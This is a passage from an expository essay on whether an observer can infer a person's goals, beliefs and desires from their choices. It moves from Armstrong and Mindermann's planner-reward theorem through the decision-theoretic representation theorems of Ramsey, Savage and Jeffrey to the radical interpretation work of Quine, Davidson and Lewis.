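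How much an observer can learn about the reward from someone's choices depends on what he assumes about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before she settles on thrillers. If her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can do well by treating her latest choice as her favourite, but no method can reliably recover how much she values the alternatives. If instead she is Boltzmann rational with a known amount of noise, and her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth, the observer can also recover those values from her choices, once he fixes their sum.

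### Does a preference for simplicity help?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that ranking planner-reward pairs this way favours the degenerate ones.

Suppose the program for the simplest pair compatible with a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so adds only a few bits. A few more bits turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner ignores its input and runs the policy. The greedy planner needs a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches. The program for every degenerate pair is therefore at most some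 small number of bits, c, longer than the program for the simplest pair. Negating a pair means inserting two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its negated twin also differ by at most c bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this much, given a programming language in which those basic operations are short. But to show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, they also need the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and errors, to be much longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, but give only informal arguments.

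One of the arguments is that human psychology is complicated. It is, but so is the policy it produces, and the argument works only if the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program that produces that policy. Perhaps people's brains do contain something like goals and a faulty process for pursuing them, and the shortest program for Joe's behaviour uses both. A degenerate pair would then be the sensible one with a wrapper around it, and so slightly longer. Even a slight difference can matter. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, as is usual in simplicity rankings of this kind, a pair that is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable. A similar argument could be made in physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a single law that whatever happened was bound to happen, and run the best physical theory to fill in the details. This theory would be barely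 longer than the real one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Armstrong and Mindermann have a better argument. A sensible pair specifies how far the person falls short of her goals in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to include such details. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is trivial, because it is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy planners and exactly one at every step for the anti-greedy planner. If no short calculation can derive a person's errors from her policy, the sensible pair must contain information that the degenerate pairs don't, and so must be longer.

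Nobody has found such a calculation, and Armstrong and Mindermann take the long search as evidence that there isn't one. They add that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. All this makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't settle it, since people may disagree about something that has a short description.

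*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the premise that human values are irreducibly complex, on the grounds that many of them follow from others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccination will help, an observer can infer that she wants the vaccination, so her reward function needs no separate entry for it. But the inference works only if Miriam pursues her goals sensibly, which is an assumption about her planner.

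The negated pair is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A second Joe could have rewards of 0 for fruit, 0.4 for cake and 1 for the stale sandwich, subtract 0.5 from the food in front, and take the *lowest* total. He loves stale sandwiches but makes exactly the same choices as the fruit lover. The two descriptions are about the same length, so simplicity gives the director no reason to prefer either.

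### Which language, and which kind of simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A programmer could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and all its rivals take up pages, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their argument would fail there. A program's lengths in any two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how long a translator can be. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to identify the natural reference computers, assuming that unnatural ones should be hard for the others to emulate. He proved that this method gives no answer for the set of all computers.

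*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that compression and prediction work with any reference machine, whereas an agent that acts on a badly chosen one may stay biased forever. Decomposing a policy into a planner and a reward is like the second case, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so no later observation can correct a bad start. The proof about degenerate pairs requires only that basic operations be short, as they are in ordinary languages. Choosing a special language to make the sensible pair shortest would build the normative assumption into the language.

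Counting a program's running time along with its length changes little. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner seems slow because it runs the policy once for every action it compares, but a version that can read the reward function's code can extract the policy and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. In a note to Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which sets out the same argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the simplicity penalties programmers use in practice would fail too.

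### Evidence from outside the policy

Joe's remarks are behaviour, just as his choices at the counter are. If he tells a helper that he wants to eat less sugar, a full policy already includes that remark, and the observer can extend all six decompositions to cover it. The sandwich lover who always takes what he likes least may also misreport what he likes. To use the remark as evidence, the director has to assume that people are usually honest and well informed about their own wishes. That assumption is sensible, but it is a premise about Joe's planner, and she can't check it without already knowing what he wants.

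Looking inside an agent can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would differ, though. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

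Reading the procedure like this only works if its parts do what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain have no labels. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that measurements of brain activity could reveal more about how people decide than their behaviour does. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training AI models on signals from the brain regions that assign value to actions and perceptions, some of which respond without the person intending it. Researchers have trained robots with simpler error signals, recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Signals like these may well help to separate wanting from choosing. But a scientist who treats one as a measure of value has to decide whether it should agree with people's choices, their ratings or the pleasure they report, and so which of these to trust when they conflict. If a region responds strongly to the cake in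 front of Joe, the response might mean that he wants cake, or it might be what causes his mistake.

In an example from Armstrong's essay, knowing an agent's whole algorithm does not settle what the agent wants. The agent starts by pressing the first of two buttons and changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. A reader replied that biology could decide between these interpretations, because a switch that lowered a living creature's evolutionary fitness probably did damage, and damaged creatures make more mistakes.

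Evolutionary history is useful evidence of this kind. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) suggests that a machine should start from the drives that humans share with other mammals, then refine its model as it learns what human thought and culture have added. This would make the sandwich lover very improbable, since animals that preferred stale food to fresh would have been less likely to survive. It helps less with cake and fruit, because the fact that a taste for sugar served our ancestors doesn't settle whether Joe wants to indulge it. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise object to treating people as efficient pursuers of evolution's goals, because human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

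### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply what ought to be the case. In their version, behaviour is the "is", the person's reward function is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner has to connect them.

The comparison with Hume is slightly loose, because what Joe wants looks like a fact about Joe, even if a hidden one, whereas Hume was writing about what people should do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is closer to Hume when it argues that records of what people chose can't establish what they ought to choose. Even a helper that knew Joe wants cake would need a reason to give people what they want. Still, "normative" is a fair word for Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions, because anyone who calls Joe's choice of cake a mistake is holding him to a standard,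 and his behaviour doesn't reveal which standard applies.

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Like social skills, these judgements feel easy to make but are very hard to program.

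## Can a rational chooser's beliefs be separated from her desires?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof works because the observer knows nothing about the planner. An observer who assumes that a person plans perfectly, always taking the action with the highest expected utility, still has two unknowns, because expected utility depends on both her beliefs and her desires. Someone who buys flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it.

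*Representation theorems* can separate a person's beliefs from her desires only by making assumptions about what she values and which options she can rank, and her choices can't confirm those assumptions. The theorems prove that if her preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility. A 1981 survey by Peter Fishburn already covered 28 of them. The most ambitious ones also prove that only one set of probabilities fits, and only one set of utilities apart from the choice of scale and zero point. The proofs are sound, so if the assumptions hold, enough choices would reveal her beliefs and desires together.

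### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey sketched an early version in "Truth and Probability", published in 1931. He began with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called *ethically neutral*. Whether a tossed coin lands heads will usually do. Suppose she would rather have a week in Rome than a week in Oslo. She can have Rome on heads and Oslo on tails, or Oslo on heads and Rome on tails. If she is indifferent between these bets, her probability for heads must be one half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain. With p for that probability, indifference means that

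p·u(Rome) + (1 − p)·u(Oslo) = p·u(Oslo) + (1 − p)·u(Rome),

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(Rome) − u(Oslo)) = 0. The two cities differ in utility, so p is ½.

We can then use the coin to measure her utilities. Let a week in Oslo be worth 0 and a week in Rome 10. If she is indifferent between a week in Lisbon and a coin toss for Rome or Oslo, Lisbon is worth 5. Anything she values as much as a coin toss for Lisbon or Oslo is worth 2.5. With these utilities, we can measure the probabilities she gives to other events. If she is indifferent between a holiday worth 3 and "Rome if it rains here tomorrow, Oslo otherwise", she gives rain a probability of 0.3.

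This last step assumes that rain at home tomorrow makes no difference to how much she would enjoy Rome. The method also needs at least one ethically neutral proposition, and some philosophers doubt that it can rely on one. Donald Davidson rejected the method for radical interpretation because the interpreter would have to describe the bets in words she understands, but her language is one of the things he is trying to work out.

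### Savage's acts

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) did without the special coin. Savage started with *states*, which are ways the world might turn out, and *consequences*, which include everything the person cares about. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state. If she would rather win £100 in the event of A than in the event of B, she thinks A more likely. Savage proved that if her preferences between acts obey his axioms, comparisons like this yield a single probability for every event, and her preferences between gambles yield her utilities.

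The comparison works only if £100 is worth the same to her whether A or B happens. If the prize were an umbrella, she might bet on rain only because an umbrella is no use to her in sunshine. Savage's axioms exclude this case by requiring her to rank consequences in the same order in every state. But they allow her to prefer more money to less in every state and still need it more in some states than in others. Economists call both cases *state-dependent utility*.

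Consider a farmer who may sign one of two free contracts. One pays her £1,000 if there is a drought, and the other pays £1,000 if the year is wet. She signs the drought contract, and her choices among other contracts fit all of these interpretations:

| Interpretation | Probability of drought | Value of £1,000 in a drought | Value of £1,000 in a wet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs money more in a drought | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
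| Expects a drought | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Needs money equally in both | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

In every row, the probability of drought times the value of the money in a drought is 2, and the corresponding product for a wet year is 1. If the values of other sums change in proportion, the three interpretations agree about every contract anyone could offer her. An observer can produce as many more as he likes. He picks any probabilities above zero and sets

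new utility in a state = old probability × old utility ÷ new probability.

Savage's uniqueness result holds, because money is worth the same in both states only in the last row. But if one of the other rows describes the farmer, Savage's method wrongly concludes that her probability is 2/3.

The difference matters to anyone advising her. Suppose a good forecast puts the chance of drought at 0.4. If the first row is right, the drought contract is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to her and the other contract is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she should keep the drought contract. If the second row is right, the drought contract is worth 1 and the other is worth 3, so she should switch.

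Showing her the forecast would settle the matter only if the adviser knew that she believed it. If she keeps the drought contract, he can still explain her choice with the second row's utilities by supposing that she half-trusts the forecast and now puts the chance of drought at about 0.73.

Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, gave axioms within Savage's framework for people whose utilities depend on events, and found that the probabilities are then no longer unique. They also gave economic reasons for singling out one distribution as a person's "subjective probabilities", which may be a useful convention. An economist who only wants to predict which contracts the farmer will sign can use any row of the table. But *Realism and representations in decision theory*, an undated draft, argues that representations can determine the same preferences without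 being psychologically equivalent, and the farmer's case seems to support this.

More evidence can help. An economist might ask the farmer whether she would rather have £1,000 in a drought year or £1,000 in a wet one. Her answer would show in which kind of year she values the money more, but nobody can actually give her this choice, because nobody controls the weather. Where people can influence events, how much they spend on doing so is also informative, though in general it isn't enough to identify their beliefs. The economist could also ask the farmer how likely she thinks a drought is. This is usually the sensible thing to do, but like taking Joe's word about sugar, it assumes that she reports her own mind accurately.

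### Jeffrey and Bolker's open probabilities

In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, the person ranks propositions, including propositions about what she does, rather than dealing with separate acts, states and consequences. Each proposition has a probability and a desirability. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Jeffrey's theory is more realistic than Savage's because she never has to rank anything she considers impossible.

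The disadvantage is that even complete and faultless preferences leave her probabilities partly open. Let a proposition that is bound to be true have desirability 0. If a probability function P and a desirability function u fit her preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c·u(X)) and u′(X) = u(X) ÷ (1 + c·u(X)),

for any number c that keeps the expression in brackets positive for everything she considers possible. The product of probability and desirability stays the same for each proposition, and u′ ranks propositions in the same order as u.

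*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of Karla, who considers two pieces of news. Both say that she will have a successful career and that it will snow in December, but one places the snow in London and the other in Copenhagen. Say the London news has a probability of 0.20 and a desirability of 2, and the Copenhagen news 0.24 and 1. Setting c to 0.5 changes the London figures to 0.40 and 1, and the Copenhagen figures to 0.36 and about 0.67. Karla prefers the London news under both sets of figures, but the Copenhagen news is more probable under the first and the London news under the second, so her preferences don't show which she thinks more likely.

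Hattiangadi and Stefánsson hold that an observer can reverse the order in this way for any two logically independent propositions that are neither close to impossible nor close to neutral in value. This claim is too strong. If Karla didn't care where it snowed, and so found the two pieces of news equally desirable, the formula would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

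### One answer, for real people, from physical facts

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson test an argument that the physical facts settle what is in a person's mind, because an ideal interpreter who knew all those facts could deduce what she believes and wants. Representation theorems seem to show how the interpreter could do this. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that every existing theorem either allows several interpretations, sets conditions that no ordinary person meets, or requires information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

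Jeffrey's theory allows several interpretations of Karla. Its defenders could restore a single ranking of her probabilities by assuming that her utilities have no upper or lower limit, since only c = 0 would then keep the expression in brackets positive. But then she would value some gambles without limit. For example, suppose a gamble yields 2 units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Few people value anything that much, and it would be odd if having beliefs required it.

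Davidson was more relaxed about rival interpretations and compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperatures. The comparison works for the zero point of a utility scale but not for Karla's beliefs about snow. Switching from one probability function to the other changes which city she considers more likely to have snow, while switching temperature scales never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Another suggestion, from David Lewis's work on language, is to prefer interpretations that use more natural properties. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that neither of Karla's probability functions is more natural than the other.

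Savage's theory avoids the problem by requiring too much of the chooser, who must have preferences over every function from states to consequences. These include *constant acts*, which have the same consequence whatever happens. Suppose Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity. She must then have a preference about an act that leads to the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. She knows that no such act is possible. In 2018 Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two constant acts are enough for a theorem like Savage's, but even two may be more than Karla can make sense of.

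A better reply draws on *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, where Elliott (2021) observes that constant acts are quite plausible for someone who cares about only a few things, because her consequences can then be very broad. He also thinks a theory of belief and desire needs only to fit typical people fairly well. Both points weaken the objection, but most people care about many things, and preferences about impossible acts are more than a slight idealisation.

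Switching to a theory that describes real choices better doesn't help. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, uses "decision weights" inferred from what people choose. These weights correspond to some degrees of belief, but the theory doesn't determine which. It also assumes that people simplify a decision before they make it, and we can't tell how from their choices.

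The remaining theorems use extra information. James Joyce added to Jeffrey's theory a basic relation of being more confident in one proposition than in another. Combined with Karla's preferences, this relation yields a single probability function. But the interpreter was supposed to discover how confident Karla is, and he can't read that off her behaviour. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. The interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see how he could offer her a conditional. He could ask which conditional sentence she would prefer to be true, but only after working out which of her words means "if".

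Defenders of radical interpretation can reply that the interpreter should use a principle of charity and assume that Karla's beliefs are reasonable given her evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first have to know how she understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any evidence. Lewis might have answered that philosophers haven't yet found all the constraints on interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concede that a better theory is possible but doubt that anyone will find it, because its axioms would have to be weak enough for everyone with beliefs to satisfy and strong enough to leave only one interpretation.

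Their argument is convincing against an interpreter who may use only existing theorems and physical facts. Economists are rarely so restricted, since they share a language with the people they study and can tolerate some error. For them, the trilemma is mainly a reminder to check where a unique answer came from.

### Where would the preferences come from?

All these theorems take a person's preferences as given. Elliott argues that her choices could not reveal enough of those preferences, even if she were ideally rational and the observer knew what she would do in situations that never arise.

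He begins with an argument of Lewis's about an ordinary man called Karl. Some possibilities differ only in ways that Karl will never have evidence about and can't influence. Suppose three of them differ in how his distant descendants fare after his death, which may be badly, fairly or well. The observer has several ways to fill in Karl's attitudes:

| Interpretation | Probabilities (badly, fairly, well) | Values (badly, fairly, well) | Weighted average value |
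|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 6, 9 | 7 |
| Unconcerned | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 | 7 |
| Malicious | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 6, 3 | 7 |

The remaining probability of 0.4 goes to other possibilities, which all three interpretations treat alike. Nothing Karl ever sees or does distinguishes the three cases in the table, so only their total probability of 0.6 and their average value of 7 affect his decisions. Whatever he learns, he makes the same choices whether he is hopeful, unconcerned or malicious.

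Karl's beliefs and values might be separate states of his brain, each with its own effects. An observer could then ask what his beliefs would lead to if combined with other values. This might rule out the unconcerned interpretation, since the hopeful beliefs with the unconcerned values average 6 instead of 7. It wouldn't rule out the malicious one, which uses the hopeful one's numbers in reverse order. Like the negated Joe, the malicious Karl is a mirror image of the ordinary one, but here the planner is perfect in both.

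This argument concerns matters Karl cannot control, but Elliott thinks Karl's choices also fail to reveal his preferences among things he can do. An observer who knows how Karl would act after any course of experience learns only his favourite option in each case. To find out how Karl ranks his second and third choices, the observer would need an experience from which Karl learned only that his favourite was unavailable. Real experiences consist of detailed sights and sounds, which change his other beliefs as well.

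The observer might instead ask what Karl would choose if he had only two options. On an ordinary evening he has a hundred or more, including going out for Thai food, dancing like a chicken and singing a Springsteen ballad. Suppose the observer wants to know how he ranks the eighty-third and eighty-fourth. To choose between just those two, Karl would have to believe that everything else had become impossible. He would need to rethink how the world works, and a choice made in that state of mind would reveal little about his present preferences.

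Elliott accepts that small restrictions do no harm. When a cafeteria runs out of cake, its customers learn that there is no cake, but their other beliefs stay the same. Most of the data economists use involve small restrictions like this, so his argument does not affect ordinary studies of demand. It does count against the hope of using a theorem to derive a full account of someone's mind from her choices, because the observer would need to know a very large part of her preference ranking.

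Even a choice between two dishes reveals a preference only if the observer knows what the chooser thinks they are. Beck retells a case in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes from this that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long made this argument against revealed preference theory. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. He thought economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they had to avoid mentioning unobservable states of mind.

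Games illustrate his point. A player who moves first cares which outcome her opponent then picks, but she never chooses between those outcomes herself, so no choice of hers reveals how she ranks them. Her own move also depends on what she expects her opponent to do. On Thoma's way of describing options, Sam chose avocado. But an observer trying to separate Sam's beliefs from her desires can't start with that description, because he would need to know some of her beliefs to give it.

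### Alice and Bob

An observer may know everything a rational person believes about the outside world and still misjudge what she wants, because she may be unsure of it herself. Suppose Alice wants to give some money in line with her own values, but doesn't know whether those values, properly understood, are about people or about animals. She gives people a probability of 0.6 and animals 0.4. Bob is sure that he cares about both, with a weight of 0.6 on people and 0.4 on animals.

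A charity for people scores 10 if people are what matters and 0 if animals are. A charity for animals scores the reverse. A third charity, which does some good for both, scores 7 either way. The weighted totals are 6, 4 and 7, so Alice and Bob both give to the third. Suppose a helper finds out that Alice's values are really about people. It should move her money to the first charity, where it does 10 units of good instead of 7, and leave Bob's where it is. An observer who had seen only their donations couldn't tell whose money to move.

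The obvious reply is that Alice would try to find out. Learning the answer would raise her expected score from 7 to 10, so she should be willing to give up almost 3 units for it, perhaps by spending time with a moral philosopher, while Bob would give up nothing to learn it. If the helper told them both the answer, only Alice would move her money. If the helper knows no more about Alice's values than she does, it should also give to the third charity on her behalf, so the difference between her and Bob doesn't affect its choice.

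This reply works whenever Alice can look for information or the helper can talk to her. In the original case, neither is possible while the observer is watching, and some real questions about values may be like that because nobody yet knows the answer. Even then, her full policy differs from Bob's, and a good enough observer might predict from the rest of her behaviour how she would respond to an answer.

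The reply also assumes that Alice is rational about her own uncertainty. Real people often avoid thinking about what they value, or change their minds because a speaker was charming. If Bob moved his money after an evening with the philosopher, an observer would have to decide whether Bob had discovered what he wanted all along or had started to want something new.

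## How do charity principles choose between rival interpretations?

Choices alone don't separate a person's beliefs from her desires, so an interpreter has to add assumptions about what people are generally like. The best known is charity, which assumes that she is largely rational and largely right. Charity principles are very good at ruling out absurd interpretations, but they depend on the interpreter's own idea of what is reasonable. They can also fail to decide between interpretations whose differences matter a lot to anyone who wants to help her.

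### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist later finds that people assent to the word only when a rabbit is present, and writes down "rabbit". But attached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so "gavagai" might mean those. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would need their word for "same". If he translates that word as "belongs with", the answers fit rabbit parts as well as rabbits. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*.

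Beliefs make the problem worse because a translator can defend almost any translation by crediting the speaker with strange enough beliefs, as Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. Quine's remedy was charity, a term from the philosopher Neil Wilson. The translator imagines himself in the speaker's situation and credits her with the beliefs he would have there. Quine treated this as sound practice rather than a law, and let the translator depart from it where that would greatly simplify his account.

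### Davidson's procedure

Davidson gave charity a larger role. His interpreter starts from the attitude of *holding a sentence true*. The interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true, perhaps because she utters it and seems sincere, before he knows what it means. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) compares this with decision theory, where a choice results from belief and desire together. Holding a sentence true similarly results from belief and meaning together. To solve for meaning, the interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

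He begins with logic. If adding a certain word turns sentences she accepts into sentences she rejects, and the reverse, the word probably means "not". He then looks for sentences she accepts at some times and rejects at others. She accepts one when rain is falling nearby and rejects it on dry days, so he supposes it means "it's raining". Later, he interprets more abstract sentences by looking at which sentences she treats as evidence for others. If accepting some other sentence makes her more confident that it is raining, that sentence may mean there is a patter on the roof.

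All these guesses are open to revision. Suppose she accepts the rain sentence while a neighbour's hose is spraying her window. The interpreter could change his translation to "water is hitting the window", or keep "it's raining" and conclude that she is mistaken. If she takes the sentence back after looking outside, a mistake is the better explanation. Under charity, he can still find errors, but only against a background of things she gets right. Davidson's rough advice is that the interpreter should care more about agreeing on general regularities than on single cases, and more about agreeing on things in plain view than on things that are hidden or hard to see.

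The rain sentence could in principle be about the light reaching the speaker's eyes or the nerves it stimulates, rather than rain, since these also help cause her to accept it. Quine tied such sentences to patterns of stimulated nerves, while Davidson tied them to objects that speaker and interpreter can both see. When two people notice a lion and each sees the other hide, the nearest cause their reactions share is the lion, because they don't share any nerves. Davidson thought this shared situation also gave each of them a first chance to notice a mistake, as when one of them sees a lion in poor light and reacts as though it were a gazelle.

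### Starting from preferences

Davidson came to think that knowing which sentences a speaker holds true gives an interpreter too little to start from. Holding a sentence true has no direct connection with action, and a plain yes or no doesn't show how strongly one sentence supports another. Decision theory supplies degrees of belief but, as with Ramsey's bets, it assumes we already understand the chooser's language. Davidson therefore combined decision theory with his theory of interpretation in a *unified theory*. The interpreter starts out knowing only which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, and from many such preferences he tries to work out what she means, believes and wants all at once.

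The interpreter first needs to identify the speaker's logical connectives, words such as "not" and "or". In Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson borrows, a speaker is indifferent to a tautology such as "it will snow or it won't", because she learns nothing from it. If she would welcome the news that a sentence is true, she can't also welcome the news that it is false. The interpreter looks for a connective for which her preferences follow this rule when he reads it as "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both", so finding this one connective gives him the others.

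He can then measure her beliefs. Let des(s) be how desirable she finds the truth of a sentence s, and give tautologies a desirability of 0. Jeffrey's theory implies that

prob(s) = 1 ÷ (1 − des(s)/des(not-s)).

Davidson's example compares "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose both have a desirability of 1 for the speaker. Peace can score as low as the quarter because she is already almost sure of it, so hearing that it will last is only mildly good news. The sentences differ in how bad it would be for her if they were false. If nuclear war has a desirability of −99 and finding no quarter has one of −0.01, the formula gives peace a probability of 0.99 and the quarter a probability of about 0.01. The interpreter then uses these probabilities to see what raises and lowers the speaker's confidence in each sentence, and works out meanings as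 before.

Rabinowicz finds several gaps in this. Davidson's first two attempts to identify a connective failed, and the Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that the principle behind one of them was false. The final test still allows the connective to mean "neither … nor". On that reading, the sentence meant to be a tautology is a contradiction, which has no place in the speaker's preference ranking, so the rule is never applied. An extra condition excludes this case, but the connective could still mean "it is impossible that both". Rabinowicz thinks that the interpreter can handle this by guessing a meaning and checking whether the rest of her preferences then make sense.

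Another gap, harder to close, concerns what Jeffrey's theorem requires. For every consistent proposition, there must be a more specific consistent one. For any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, there must also be a single proposition exactly as strong as all of them together. Rabinowicz reports a proof that no language can meet both requirements, because a language's sentences can be numbered one by one, which makes them too few. An approximate version of the theorem might be enough for Davidson, who accepted some indeterminacy, but he never supplied one. His theory shows how meaning, belief and desire constrain one another, but it remains only a sketch of a procedure for identifying all three.

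### Could an interpreter do without charity?

Davidson called charity "the only policy available if we want to understand other people", and thought that a creature has no beliefs unless charity applies to it. By charity he meant neither generosity nor a guess that most people will turn out to be sensible.

Davidson's reasoning starts from how we tell one belief from another. Suppose we say that someone believes it is raining, but rain never prompts this belief, she doesn't expect the ground to be wet, and she sees no connection between rain and clouds. It is hard to say what makes her belief a belief about *rain*. She can be wrong about the weather on a given afternoon, but if enough of these connections are missing, she has no belief about rain to be wrong. Davidson concluded that an interpreter who finds large-scale disagreement with a speaker undermines his own grounds for saying what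 the speaker believes. He said the same of values, so an interpreter has to match a speaker's values to his own in enough cases to make sense of the rest.

McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if having beliefs guaranteed that most of them were true, nobody could seriously wonder whether the external world or other minds exist. People do wonder, so charity can't be a condition of having beliefs. In McGinn's own method, the interpreter first works out what the speaker perceives and only then ascribes beliefs and meanings to her. Davidson thought general scepticism was unintelligible, so the objection would not have troubled him, but anyone who finds scepticism intelligible has a reason to doubt his premise. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues more broadly that nothing Davidson says about interpretation supports his view of the mind. An interpreter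 may need to assume agreement to get started, but this could be a fact about interpreters, and it doesn't follow that anything they couldn't interpret would lack a mind.

Davidson's case also seems weaker for desires than for beliefs. He argued that the objects of a person's beliefs and values are what cause them, and that an interpreter can identify those objects by looking for causes the two people share. Rain causes the belief that it is raining. But people often want what isn't there, and a farmer may want rain because there hasn't been any. The interpreter can't identify what she wants by looking for what caused her to want it.

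### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked a more general question about Karl, the ordinary man whose hopes for his descendants never affect his choices. He asked what would follow about Karl's mind if an interpreter knew every physical fact about him, down to the charges of his particles. Lewis used the interpreter only to make the question vivid. In his words, the question is "how do the facts determine these facts?"

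Lewis proposed six constraints on how we interpret Karl. *Charity* requires attributing to him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. *Rationalisation* requires that these beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. The other four concern language. Karl's sentences should have meanings on which he and his neighbours generally try to speak the truth, and those meanings should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

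These constraints allow different starting points. Davidson's interpreter begins with speech. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour, of which speech is only one kind, before working out what his words mean. He thought Davidson relied too heavily on language and too little on how beliefs show in other actions.

Lewis also noticed that a crude principle of charity would be unfair to Karl, because it would credit him with knowledge he had no chance to acquire. We should expect him to make the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis suggested that Karl and his interpreters share roughly the same method of learning from experience and roughly the same basic values, and differ because they have lived different lives. Training can also affect the method and the values themselves, so these may not match exactly. Karl may have learned to like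 raw eel, for example, while his interpreters have not.

### What Lewis came to think

Many philosophers know Lewis's view only from his 1974 paper, and Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that they have misunderstood it as a result. Lewis later thought he had conceded too much to Davidson. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he regretted stating the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl's own behaviour had to settle everything about him.

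In the mature view that Elliott reconstructs, beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. A state counts as a desire for coffee because of the role it plays in *folk psychology*, the largely unspoken theory people use to explain and predict one another. Other things being equal, someone in that state goes where she thinks the coffee is. The state need only play this role in most people, so Karl might believe he is a fool even though nothing he does suggests it, because he is in a state that works as that belief in most people.

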